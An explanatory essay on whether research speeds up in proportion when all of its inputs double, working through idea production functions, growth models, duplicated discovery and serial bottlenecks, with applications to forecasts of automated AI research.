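# Whether research speeds up in proportion when all its inputs are doubled

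## The thought experiment and the terms needed to state it

Returns to scale describe how much output rises when all inputs rise by the same proportion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026), who heads economics at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, compares the production of ordinary goods with research. Doubling the labour, capital and land used to make goods at least doubles output, because at worst everyone does the same things twice. Doubling the inputs to research carries no such guarantee, because a second team that duplicates the first writes the same paper or draws the same blueprint again. Trammell calls this repeated work "mostly worthless".

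Whether technology would advance twice as fast in a world with twice of everything depends on how far people can divide research into different useful tasks, do those tasks at the same time, and combine the results. Trammell is interested in the question because automating research with AI would amount to a huge increase in the number of researchers. But the question is older than AI research automation, and economists developed most of the terms for it while trying to explain why incomes grow.

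### Nonrival ideas and the replication argument

A good is rival if one person's use of it prevents someone else's, as with a lathe or an hour of an engineer's time. It is nonrival if everyone can use it at once without using it up, as with a design or an algorithm. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1990) built a theory of growth on this distinction and illustrated it with a maker of hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on a design for a 20-megabyte drive. It then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but no second design, because both factories can use the first one.

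This is the replication argument, which *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) states in general form. An identical factory on identical land, with identical machines and workers, should produce as much as the original, and only the rival inputs need copying.

Romer then lets the firm double its engineering time too. With 20,000 hours it designs a 30-megabyte drive that the same factories and workers can make, and its two factories now ship three times the original amount of storage. This does not show increasing returns in research, since in Romer's (invented) numbers twice the engineering time raised the capacity of the drive by only half. Output tripled because the firm put a better design into twice as many drives. The increasing returns come from using ideas to make goods. How the production of ideas responds to scale is a separate question, and the replication argument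 does little to answer it. Call the rate of technological progress after a change in inputs, divided by the rate before it, the speed-up. Replication guarantees twice the output of goods, but it guarantees a speed-up of only 1 for research, because a second team that merely repeats the first adds no progress. Any greater speed-up has to come from the second team doing something different.

### What doubles and what stays the same

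In a full doubling, the world suddenly has twice as many researchers, twice the laboratory equipment, twice the compute (the chips that run calculations and experiments), twice the data, and an economy twice as large, including its suppliers and customers. Several of these inputs need a closer description because the answer depends on the details.

In the thought experiment, the new researchers are as good as the old ones. Real expansions seldom work like this, since a field that hires quickly may have to take people it would earlier have turned away. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for measuring returns to research, lists this among the reasons research input is hard to measure. The new researchers are also different people, with their own hunches and blind spots. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance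 quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

The thought experiment doubles the number of suppliers so that prices stay the same. If a government doubles its research budget while the number of scientists and instrument makers stays fixed, part of the money goes to higher wages and more expensive instruments. As Erdil and colleagues point out, doubled spending need not mean doubled research input. The number of customers also doubles, because firms pay for research out of expected sales. In Romer's model, larger markets induce more research. If the number of researchers doubled but the number of customers did not, the market per researcher would halve, and firms would have reason to lay some researchers off.

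Doubling is hardest to define for data, because data is nonrival. Two laboratories can analyse the same archive at the same time, and copying it adds no information. Doubling the data therefore has to mean adding an equal amount of new data, such as measurements of patients, materials or stars that nobody has measured yet. For a developer of language models, it means adding as much text again, of the same quality but with different content. Chips are simpler to double because they are rival, and a second identical chip adds computing power.

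Existing knowledge is not doubled. Both halves of the doubled world start from the same textbooks, patents and code, because the experiment measures how fast technology advances from that starting point. The laws of nature also stay the same, as does the length of a serial step, a piece of research that cannot start until an earlier piece has finished. A five-year patient trial still takes five years, however many trials run beside it. Twice the compute means twice as many chips, each as fast as before, and this is one reason there may be a limit to how much work can usefully be done in parallel.

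### Speed, duration and lasting gain

The question "Would technology advance twice as fast?" does not distinguish between the speed-up on the first day, how long it lasts, and the time lead, which is how many years ahead of its old schedule a technology ends up. A larger speed-up can produce a smaller time lead if it ends sooner. Suppose a technology improves at a steady pace, and extra inputs raise that pace by half for four years, after which it drops back. The technology makes six years' worth of progress in those four years and stays two years ahead of its old schedule from then on. If the pace instead doubles for only one year, the time lead is one year.

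If the speed-up never faded, the time lead would grow forever. In most growth models it fades, because improvements get harder to find as technology advances.

A piece of evidence usually helps to estimate only one of these quantities. An experiment that doubles some teams' staff for a week measures something close to the first-day speed-up but provides hardly any information about the time lead. With forty years of data on research effort and technology, we can estimate the lasting gain fairly well, but the first-day speed-up could still have almost any value.

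### The idea production function

Economists write the link between research inputs and progress as an idea production function. Jones introduced the usual form in 1995, and with small changes of notation it is

rate of progress = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

- The rate of progress is proportional growth per year. If the price-performance of computer chips (operations per second for each dollar of hardware) goes from 100 to 110 in a year, the rate is 10%.
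- A is the level of technology. For a single technology it may be price-performance or something like it. For a whole economy it is usually total factor productivity (TFP), the output that measured labour and capital do not account for.
- S is research input, with researchers, equipment, compute and data rolled into one number, scaled so that a full doubling doubles S.
- α is a constant that makes the units come out right.
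- λ, the parallelization exponent, governs how strongly progress responds to more research input at a given moment.
- β, the difficulty exponent, governs how quickly further proportional improvements become harder as technology advances. With β = 1, a technology that has become twice as good improves at half its former percentage rate for the same research input.

Some papers write the same relation with φ instead of β. Jones, who has used both, gives the conversion β = 1 − φ.

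The first-day speed-up is the new rate of progress divided by the old one. α and A don't change overnight, so they cancel, leaving the ratio of the new S to the old S, raised to the power λ. Doubling all inputs therefore gives a speed-up of 2^λ. The table also gives the multiple of all inputs needed to double the rate of progress, which is 2^(1/λ).

| λ | Speed-up on the first day of a full doubling | Inputs needed to double the speed |
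| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.0 times |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4.0 times |

The difficulty exponent is not in this table. It starts to matter on the second day, as A begins to rise above its old path and slows progress.

The long-run effect depends on the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, called the returns to research. This is the number of times a technology eventually doubles for each doubling of research inputs. A technology with λ = 1 and β = 1 and another with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.5 both have r = 1, so a full doubling of inputs eventually leaves each twice as good as it would have been. But the first immediately starts improving twice as fast, while the second starts improving only 1.41 times as fast and keeps its smaller advantage for longer. Knowing r alone is not enough to tell them apart. Trammell makes the corresponding point that experiments need careful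 design to separate the diminishing returns to working in parallel from those that come from problems getting harder.

### Doubling the staff and doubling everything

Much of what people say about "twice the research" is about doubling only the number of researchers. That is a smaller change than doubling every input, because the new researchers have to share the existing microscopes and chips.

A common model sets S equal to L^0.6 × K^0.4, where L stands for researchers and K for everything else they use. The exponent 0.6 is labour's share of research costs. Because the exponents add up to one, doubling both L and K doubles S. Doubling L alone multiplies S by 2^0.6, or about 1.52. If λ = 0.7, this multiplies the pace of progress by 1.52^0.7, or about 1.34, while doubling both inputs multiplies it by 2^0.7, or about 1.62. Someone who watched only headcount and the pace of progress would infer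 an exponent of 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7) and might well mistake it for λ. They would then expect a full doubling to multiply the pace by about 1.34 instead of 1.62.

The labour share of 0.6 is illustrative, and the true share differs between fields. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* estimated idea production functions for two computer vision tasks and found that research on them was notably more capital-intensive than traditional research. When the labour share is lower, adding staff without adding equipment speeds up research less.

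This way of combining inputs also assumes that adding more of one input can raise output without limit. There is a limit if researchers and machines do different jobs and neither can do the other's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research as a range of tasks, some of which only people can do, and proves that total research capacity stays below a fixed multiple of human labour however much compute is added. The multiple depends on the share of tasks AI can do and on how well one task substitutes for another. If AI can do half the tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 (anything below 1 means they substitute poorly), and human labour and compute start out equal, measured by the work they can do, then doubling compute alone raises research capacity by a third in that model. Unlimited compute doubles research capacity, which is the same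 gain as doubling both compute and human labour.

A widely used measure of research effort is the "effective number of researchers", which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues built in 2020 by dividing research spending by a wage for researchers. The OECD stresses that this is not a headcount, because research spending also buys equipment and materials. Doubling this measure is therefore closer to doubling everything inside the laboratory than to doubling only the staff, although it leaves out the suppliers and customers outside.

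### Why λ might differ from one

Jones introduces λ to allow for duplicated research, which may mean that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of innovation. But he permits any value of λ above zero, including values above 1.

The most obvious reason for a low value is duplication. Two groups that know the same literature will often see the same promising next step, and the one that finishes second adds little beyond a check on the first. Economists call this the "stepping on toes" effect.

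Coordination is another. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on how human effort scales in work done with AI, draws on Brooks's law, which it describes as the rule that communication overhead grows with the square of team size. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk to each other, and twenty people form 190. A doubled world could avoid this by having twice as many teams of the same size. But teams that do not talk to each other are the most likely to repeat each other's work, so some of the time saved on meetings would be lost to duplication.

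Other forces push upward. A larger field can support narrower specialists. A laboratory of ten has someone who looks after the electron microscope on Fridays, and a field twice the size may have room for someone who does it full time and far better. Fixed costs are also spread over more users. Once somebody has written a software library or drawn up a standard, twice as many people can use it with almost no extra effort, and the people who would have written a second one are free for other work. Spillovers, the benefits that research in one place brings to research elsewhere, grow too, because each result has twice as many potential users and neighbouring fields have also doubled. Much of the benefit from neighbouring fields arrives late, though, since they must first discover something, so it would prolong the speed-up more than it would increase it at first.

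Theory alone does not determine whether λ is above or below one. Statistical studies tend to find that it is below one. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to increasing research inputs. This is evidence against a speed-up of 2, but it is weaker than it appears, because these studies typically measure input by research spending or the number of full-time researchers. If wages rise along with spending, or equipment does not keep up with staff numbers, progress increases less than it would if every input had grown in proportion, so the studies underestimate λ.

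## What growth models predict

How long a speed-up lasts depends on the difficulty exponent β, and growth economists disagree about whether progress gets harder across the whole economy or only within each product. Their models fall into three families, which Jones (1998), in *Growth*, compared in one framework. After all inputs double, technology advances faster forever in Romer's model and faster for a time in the semi-endogenous model. In the second-wave models, it returns to its old pace because firms spread the extra research over twice as many products.

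### Romer's model

In Jones's simplified version of Romer's model, the rate of progress is a constant times the number of researchers. In the notation used so far, λ = 1 and β = 0. If research inputs are constant and technology grows by 1.25% a year, doubling all the inputs permanently raises growth to 2.5% a year. After fifty years, technology is 87% better than it would have been without the doubling. The increase in growth is permanent only because β = 0. With λ = 0.75, growth would rise by a factor of 1.68 instead of 2, but the increase would still be permanent.

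Setting β to zero means that each discovery helps later researchers just enough for the same number of them to keep adding the same percentage to the stock of knowledge every year. Young (1998) explains in *Growth without Scale Effects* that Romer introduced this assumption to keep growth from petering out, as it had in earlier models. Romer concluded that the stock of human capital, meaning skills and training, determines the growth rate, and that a large population alone does not. Doubling all of research's inputs includes doubling the number of skilled people, so it increases human capital too.

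The main evidence against the model comes from twentieth-century growth. If β were zero, growth would speed up as the research workforce grew, and Jones points out that exponential population growth would make the growth rate itself rise exponentially. Young notes that in the major OECD economies, the number of scientists and engineers in research and development rose several-fold over a few decades while TFP growth stayed constant or declined. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on how AI might speed up technological progress, cites Bloom and colleagues' estimate that the effective number of researchers has risen about twentyfold since 1930, while the rate of progress has stayed roughly constant. Under Romer's equation, the rate of progress would also have risen about twentyfold.

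Evidence from a million years ago up to the twentieth century fits both Romer's model and the semi-endogenous model, so it does not help to choose between them. Jones cites work by Michael Kremer showing that this evidence is consistent with a link between population and faster growth, as Romer's model predicts, but Kremer also showed that it fits the semi-endogenous model. Assuming that β is tiny instead of zero doesn't help Romer's model much either. The speed-up from a doubling would then last so long that Romer's model would be a good approximation, but growth should still have accelerated as research expanded, and it didn't.

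### The semi-endogenous model, step by step

Jones's 1995 model lets β be greater than zero. Economists call it semi-endogenous because progress comes from research that people choose to do, but the long-run rate of progress depends on how fast research inputs grow, and ultimately on population growth. If β is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help researchers, but not enough to keep percentage growth constant. If β is above 1, past discoveries make even absolute improvements harder to find.

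Write g for the rate of progress, so that the idea production function is g = α × S^λ × A^(−β), and let research inputs S grow at a steady rate n. Then S^λ grows at rate λn. A grows at rate g, so A^(−β) shrinks at rate βg. Putting the two together,

growth rate of g = λn − βg

The growth rate g rises when it is below λn/β and falls when it is above, so it settles at λn/β. At that rate, the growth of inputs exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. This long-run rate equals r × n, where r is the returns to research and n is the growth rate of inputs.

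Now double S overnight and let it go on growing at rate n. The rate of progress jumps to 2^λ times its old value. Technology is now advancing faster, so difficulty also mounts faster, while inputs grow no faster than before. Progress starts to slow. The slowdown is easiest to follow through 1/g, which measures how long a given small percentage improvement takes:

yearly change in 1/g = β − λn × (1/g)

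This equation is linear, and its solution is simple: the gap between 1/g and its old value shrinks at rate λn. The doubling cuts 1/g to 2^(−λ) of its old value, so

speed-up after t years = 1 / [1 − (1 − 2^(−λ)) × e^(−λnt)]

This equals 2^λ at t = 0 and approaches 1 as t grows. Faster input growth makes the speed-up fade sooner, because inputs would have reached the doubled level sooner even without the doubling.

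Inputs that grow at rate n double every ln 2 / n years, so doubling them today puts them permanently ln 2 / n years ahead of schedule. Technology has no lead at first, because existing knowledge did not double, but its lead approaches the same ln 2 / n years. This is because A^β rises by αβ × S^λ each year, which makes it a running total of past research effort. From the doubling onwards, the doubled world adds to its total what the old world would have added ln 2 / n years later. It starts with a smaller total than the old world would have had by then, but this shortfall stays fixed while the totals grow without limit, so it shrinks towards zero as a share of the total.

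The doubled path therefore ends up ln 2 / n years ahead of the old one. This lead is the time inputs normally take to double, and it doesn't depend on λ or β, provided β is above zero. A field whose inputs double every two years ends up two years ahead, and one whose inputs double every thirty years ends up thirty years ahead. The exponents determine how much better the technology is at the end. Growth at λn/β for ln 2 / n years multiplies the level of technology by 2^(λ/β), which is the lasting gain defined earlier as r doublings.

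### The aggregate economy

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies this model to the whole economy with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. It takes both values from Bloom and colleagues, who assume λ and estimate β from growth between 1930 and 2015. Research inputs grew by 4.3% a year in that period, which the paper rounds to 4%. Steady growth in TFP is then 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year. The table shows how the economy changes after a full doubling.

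| Years after the doubling | Speed-up | Growth in technology per year | Technology compared with the old path | Time lead in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.68 | 2.10% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.54 | 1.92% | 1.04 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1.43 | 1.79% | 1.07 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 1.29 | 1.61% | 1.12 | 8.9 |
| 50 | 1.10 | 1.37% | 1.19 | 14.2 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 1.28% | 1.23 | 16.6 |
| Eventually | 1.00 | 1.25% | 1.24 | 17.3 |

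Keeping all research inputs at double what they would have been for a century would leave technology less than a quarter better than it would otherwise have been. But the speed-up fades slowly, and it takes about 19 years to build up half of the final time lead.

The first row of the table is much less certain than the last. If λ is 1 instead of 0.75, Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β rises from 2.4 to 3.1, because growing difficulty then accounts for all of the fall in research productivity in the model. The first-day speed-up becomes 2.00, but the final level of technology is 1.25 times the old path, almost the same as before, and the final time lead is still 17.3 years. Bloom and colleagues say that λ is hard to estimate for the aggregate economy for this reason.

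A λ of 0.75 may be too low for a full doubling. The paper cites a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent "stepping on toes" effect comes from a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows. Average ability would not fall in a full doubling. If removing this effect closes half the gap between 0.75 and 1, λ is about 0.88 and the first-day speed-up is about 1.83.

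Sustaining the initial speed-up would take more than one doubling of inputs. The steady rate is λn/β, so technology can grow 1.68 times as fast indefinitely only if inputs also grow 1.68 times as fast, at 6.7% a year instead of 4%. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does this calculation for a tenfold speed-up lasting a decade. Research effort must first jump to 21.5 times its original level and then grow by 40% a year, reaching about 620 times that level by the end of the decade.

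The time lead also depends on input growth continuing at 4%. Population growth, which the paper puts at about 1% a year and falling, ultimately limits the number of human researchers. If inputs grew at 1%, the final gain in technology would still be 24%, but the old world would need 69 years to make the same gain.

If inputs stay constant after the doubling, the doubled world permanently makes the same advances as the old world 1.68 times as fast. Its time lead grows without limit, but the percentage growth rate falls towards zero in both worlds. Young objects that in Jones's model a larger market can renew growth only temporarily. This objection isn't evidence against the model, because population grew throughout the period the model has to explain.

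The calculation also holds inputs at exactly twice their old path. In practice, better technology makes the economy richer, so it can pay for more research. Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026), in *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, include this feedback by having the economy spend a fixed share of output on research. Such feedback raises inputs above twice their old path and makes the lasting gain larger than 24%, though long-run growth still depends on population. They also show that the return to the old pace need not be smooth. If existing knowledge makes new discoveries hard enough, and old knowledge goes out of date, technology can repeatedly overshoot its long-run path and then fall below it. They describe the parameter values behind their more complex cycles as a stress test of the theory, so those cycles are no reason to expect such swings in practice.

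### More products instead of faster progress

In the semi-endogenous model, research subsidies cannot change long-run growth, and exponential growth cannot continue without population growth. Many growth theorists found these conclusions hard to accept. In the late 1990s Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt, and Elias Dinopoulos with Peter Thompson developed the second-wave models, which give a different explanation for why growth did not accelerate.

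Young took his idea from Seabury Gilfillan, who observed in 1935 that inventors often find different solutions to the same problem at about the same time. James Watt, for example, devised a linkage to guide the piston rod of his steam engine, and in a 1901 book Gilfillan found twenty ways to do the same job. In Young's model, a larger market makes it profitable to develop more such alternatives, each of which needs its own research to keep improving. When the economy doubles, the number of product lines also doubles, so the number of researchers per line stays the same and each product improves at the same pace as before.

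Young models a doubling by merging two identical economies through free trade. Consumers have twice as many varieties to choose from and buy half as much of each. Because they value variety, output per person rises once, by a factor of 2^((1−α)/α), but the long-run growth rate does not change. Here α measures how easily one variety replaces another; it is unrelated to the constant in the idea production function.

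Young does not put a number on the gain. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) uses an elasticity of substitution between products of 4, which corresponds to α = 0.75. With that value, Young's formula gives a gain of 26%, close to the 24% in the semi-endogenous example. Growth of 2% a year would take between eleven and twelve years to produce the same gain. But the 26% comes entirely from having more kinds of products, so someone who tracked the price-performance of one kind of chip would eventually see no gain from the doubling.

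The speed-up immediately after inputs double depends on how quickly new product lines appear. In Young's model they take one period. In reality, new products take time to develop, and until they appear the doubled research workforce can work only on the old ones, so those may improve faster.

Doubling only the number of researchers can have a more lasting effect in these models than doubling everything. In Jones's version, the number of product lines rises with the population. If the number of researchers doubles while the population stays the same, each line gets twice as many researchers and permanently improves twice as fast. In Young's model, a subsidy that refunds a fixed share of research spending only increases the number of products, while one that rewards more intensive research on each product raises long-run growth.

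Jones's main criticism is that the number of product lines has to grow exactly in proportion to population. If it grows more slowly, the number of researchers per line rises and growth accelerates, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, the number of researchers per line falls, and long-run growth again depends on population growth. Within each line, β must also be exactly zero, whereas the semi-endogenous model only needs β to be above zero. Young agrees that a scale effect of exactly zero is a special case, but he denies that it is an extreme one. If a wider choice of products reduces the reward for improving any one of them, a larger economy will grow more slowly, and the long-run speed-up from a full doubling will be below 1.

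There is evidence for the proportionality. Aghion and colleagues cite Laincz and Peretto, who found that the number of US firms scales with population and that the number of research workers per firm is roughly stable. A constant β of zero within each line is harder to defend, because Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in many separate products and industries.

### The problem of too much variety

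Trammell's *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, a summary of a paper he wrote in 2025, raises a different problem. If doubling the number of products halves the research on each, then halving the number of products doubles the research on each. Suppose the elasticity of substitution is 4, products improve by 1.67% a year, and improvement is proportional to the number of researchers per product. Abolishing half of all products would immediately cut consumers' real income by about a fifth. The remaining products would then improve by 3.3% a year, and after about fourteen years consumers would be better off than if every product had been kept. Abolishing half of the remaining products would double the rate of improvement again. Trammell shows that in almost all second-wave models, taken literally, shrinking the range of products fast enough produces infinite output in arbitrarily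 little time.

He thinks this implausible, especially since any country or large firm could have tried it. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently cutting variety to early modern levels would be worth as much to people as multiplying output by about a hundred.

Trammell sees two possibilities. Either the economy has been enormously inefficient all along, which he finds much less plausible, or extra researchers on a single product add very little. Young's model already assumes the second. In a reply to a reader, Trammell describes progress on a product in that model as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of researchers, once the fixed cost of making the product has been covered. In the extreme case, there is a ceiling on how fast a product can improve, however many people work on it. This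 assumption would let the models avoid implying such inefficiency, but *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* calls it empirically questionable and points out that it almost rules out scale effects from the start. If extra researchers hardly speed up work on a product, a growing research workforce would not have accelerated growth much anyway, so the growing number of products explains little.

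One of Trammell's readers asked whether different assumptions about consumer preferences could save the models. Trammell replied that they might, but only if they were chosen so precisely that the result looked contrived. Another reader brought up the models' need for exact parameter values. Trammell answered that later models by Peretto avoid that problem but make the problem of excess variety worse. His best guess is that the growing difficulty of research explains most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per unit of research. He still gives the second-wave view some credence, largely because many growth theorists hold it.

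### Recent models with weak scale effects

Economists call a scale effect strong if a larger economy grows faster in the long run, and weak if it only reaches a higher level. The model that Aghion and colleagues published in January 2026 has weak scale effects. It accounts for Bloom and colleagues' evidence by assuming that ideas run out within each product. Firms improve their products until they hit a dead end, which happens at random to about a fifth of them each year. New firms then enter with products that can still be improved. Film cameras, for example, developed from simple boxes into single-lens reflex cameras until there was little left to improve, and digital cameras then opened up new research on sensors and image processing. In the model, research productivity can therefore fall in every product that economists examine while the economy as a whole keeps growing at a steady rate.

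This works only if new products start at a quality proportional to the current average. If they started from a fixed level, each generation of firms would repeat the gains of the last, and the model would become semi-endogenous. The paper supports the assumption with evidence that newer American manufacturing plants start out more productive than earlier ones did. It also addresses Trammell's objection by limiting how fast any product can improve.

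When the model is fitted to American data with 2% growth per person, 1.67 percentage points come from better products and 0.33 from greater variety. If population growth falls from 1% a year to zero, long-run growth falls only to 1.78%, whereas in the semi-endogenous model it would eventually fall to zero. The paper presents these figures as an illustration of the mechanism, not as a rigorous estimate.

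Aghion and colleagues say the dispute has lasted since the mid-1990s largely because, when economies adjust slowly, a change in the long-run growth rate is hard to distinguish from a change in the level. In the worked example, the semi-endogenous economy is still advancing 1.29 times as fast as before twenty years after a full doubling, so anyone with only those twenty years of data could easily mistake a temporary speed-up for a permanent one.

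## Why research cannot be split without limit

If λ is 0.75, doubling all research inputs speeds up progress by only 68%. The gain falls short of 100% because researchers repeat each other's work, start on weaker projects, fail to combine their results, or have to wait for others to finish.

### Duplicated discoveries

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples. *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) describes 264 multiples that he and Elinor Barber studied. Two people or teams had made the same discovery in 179 of them, and three had in 51. Merton thought the true number of multiples was far higher, because a scientist who sees a rival's paper often drops the project and leaves no record of it.

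The historian Derek de Solla Price pointed out in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that chance alone would give similar proportions. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree, then on average 184 apples get two hands, 61 get three and 368 get none. The thousand people therefore pick only 632 different apples. Two thousand people would pick 865, a speed-up of 1.37. But 100 people would pick 95 and 200 would pick 181, a speed-up of 1.90. Duplication reduces the speed-up much more in a crowded field than in a sparse one, so no single λ fits both.

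Scientists read each other's papers and can choose problems that nobody else is working on, but competition encourages them to choose the same one. *Parallel Research, Multiple Intellectual Property Right Protection Instruments* (Bulut and Moschini, 2005) cites a standard finding that rival firms in patent races choose projects that are more alike than would be best for society.

A small example shows how this can reduce the benefit of doubling the workforce. Suppose there are two problems, and progress on each rises in proportion to the number of researchers up to 100, then stops rising. Solving the first is worth three times as much as solving the second. If 350 researchers each go where the expected reward per person is highest, 300 work on the first problem and 50 on the second, which advances at half speed. Doubling the workforce to 700 puts 525 people on the first problem and 175 on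 the second. The second now advances at full speed, but the total value of the research rises by only a seventh. Moving 50 of the original 350 researchers from the first problem to the second would have achieved the same gain without hiring anyone.

Drug research gives an idea of how strongly real researchers cluster. *The Clinical Trials Puzzle*, whose abstract Rinesi quotes in a newsletter, examined 356,403 clinical trials from four decades. Over 96% of them involved previously tested drug targets, and the tested drugs targeted only 12% of the human interactome, the network of interacting molecules in human cells. Much of this work was useful, since a second drug for a known target may be safer or work better than the first. The 96% figure reflects caution more than duplication, but it casts doubt on whether twice as many drug researchers would study twice as many targets.

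### Trying many approaches at once

Researchers who work at the same time cannot learn from results the others don't have yet, so they lose something even if they never duplicate each other's work. Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, studied projects with many possible technical approaches, each with a low chance of success. As an invented example, each approach might take a year to test and have a 10% chance of working. The pattern does not depend on these numbers.

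| Approaches tested each year | Average years to success | Average number of tests paid for | Speed-up if the number tested each year doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 1.35 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22.8 | 1.12 |

A team that tests one approach at a time can stop as soon as one works. Twenty teams that test different approaches at once will often do unnecessary work, because several approaches succeed or the first would have been enough. If each test takes a year, adding teams cannot produce an answer sooner than that.

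Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modelled the same trade-off to inform the US Air Force's research policy. He concluded that parallel projects make most sense early in development, when they are cheap, and when the technical advance sought is large. Doubling all inputs would pay for parallel work at every stage, including late ones where a second attempt is expensive.

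Some approaches look more promising than others, and a sensible funder starts with the best. Doubling the money also pays for proposals that would otherwise have been rejected. The field would have reached many of these projects a few years later, so the extra money brings their results forward and leaves fewer projects to try. Part of what looks like a low λ may therefore be due to the difficulty exponent β.

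Results also have to reach the people who can use them. If all research inputs double, twice as many papers are published each day, but each researcher has no more time to read and so sees half as large a share of the new work. Researchers will miss more results that bear on their own work, and they will more often repeat what has already been done.

### Serial steps

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on how to tell whether a crash programme could deliver human-level AI, points out that a project is hard to accelerate with money when its sub-problems must be solved one after another. The same is true when steps inherently take a long time, such as training a machine in the physical world.

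Computer scientists describe this with Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a job can go k times as fast and the rest cannot speed up at all, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/k)

A 2019 textbook excerpted by Taylor & Francis gives the standard warning that a program that is 99% parallel runs only about 50 times as fast on 100 processors. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the same calculation to science and finds that making 40% of the work 90 times as fast makes the whole only 1.65 times as fast. He calls this estimate simplistic because it assumes the bottlenecks stay the same.

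For a single doubling, Amdahl's law can give the same speed-up as the idea production function. If about 81% of the work is parallel, twice as many researchers finish it 1.68 times as fast, the same as with λ = 0.75. But after ten doublings, which multiply the workforce by 1,024, the idea production function gives a speed-up of 181 if λ stays at 0.75, while Amdahl's law gives 5.3. Modest changes in research input therefore provide little evidence about the effects of enormous ones.

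Amdahl's law describes a single project from start to finish, but a field runs many projects at once. In a field, a long serial step may delay the speed-up without reducing it. If twice as many five-year patient trials start each year, results come almost no faster at first, but after five years twice as many trials report every year. A serial step permanently limits the pace only when each project needs the results of the one before.

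AI training runs are partly sequential, since developers use what they learn from one run to plan the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says these runs can take three months or more and are apparently the most significant slow process in AI research. It also describes a scenario in which, if no other bottlenecks emerge, full automation makes AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, less than half the length of such a run. Developers could hardly sustain that pace unless they shortened the runs or learned more from each one.

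### Twice as many researchers or researchers who are twice as fast

If people, machines and patients all ran at double speed, researchers would make the same discoveries in the same order in half the time. The speed-up would be exactly 2 whatever the value of λ, because λ only reduces the gain from having more researchers at work at once.

Suppose a project has ten steps that must be done in order, and each needs a month of thought and then a month of experiment. One researcher would finish in twenty months. If two researchers can't do any step faster than one, adding a second doesn't shorten the project. A researcher who thinks twice as fast would finish in fifteen months, and one whose experiments also run twice as fast would finish in ten.

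Forecasters sometimes treat faster researchers as if they were more researchers. *Review report of Davidson on takeoff speeds 2023* criticises a model of how quickly AI could automate the economy, built by Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. One commenter on the review supposes that coding is half of the research cycle and that an AI system takes it over. The same researchers would then work twice as fast, and because they would do no extra work in parallel, no penalty for parallel work should apply. A model that treats them as twice as many researchers, with λ = 0.7, would give a speed-up of only 1.62 times.

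### The exponents that AI forecasters assume

The value of 0.7 is the default in Davidson's model. According to the review, the model's notes support it by citing a 2020 paper by Tamay Besiroglu, but that paper's estimates range from 0.02 to 0.13. The paper contrasts them with a coefficient of about 0.2 from Sequeira and Neves's meta-analysis. With an exponent of 0.1, a full doubling would increase the pace of research by 7%. The reliability of such low estimates depends on how well they measure research input, but 0.7 remains an assumption with little support from the source cited for it.

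The reviewer also argues that duplication will be unusually bad in AI, because rival companies and countries chase the same advances and the boom attracts investors who cannot tell good projects from bad ones. A commenter replied that secretive rivals and ignorant investors are normal in research. The reviewer partly agreed but maintained that a boom draws in more such investors than usual. Even if that is true, it is a reason to expect little from a rush of new money, and it matters less for a full doubling, in which the new funders are as competent as the old ones.

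Some discussions of automated AI research use an exponent of 0.4 as a pessimistic case, citing a recollection that studies of software engineering found a similar value. With that exponent, doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by a factor of 1.32, and a fifty-fold increase speeds it up by a factor of only 4.8. With an exponent of 0.7, the fifty-fold increase gives a factor of 15, so the choice of exponent matters moderately for a doubling and a great deal for a fifty-fold increase.

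### Trammell's ceiling

If λ is constant and above zero, the usual formula implies that enough researchers can produce any pace of progress. Take a robot factory that needs two years to double its productivity. If λ is 0.75, the formula implies that about five million times as many engineers could do it in ten minutes. Trammell uses a factory like this to argue that the formula must stop holding at some point. Engineers have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds, and with today's tools they cannot do that in ten minutes however many of them there are. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would help by letting them test many changes in parallel.

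His 2026 paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. It includes whatever helps people divide research, carry out the parts at the same time, coordinate them and combine the results. One example he gives is agent teams from the AI developer Anthropic, which let a single project use more compute at once. The amount of effective research depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the parallelization technology.

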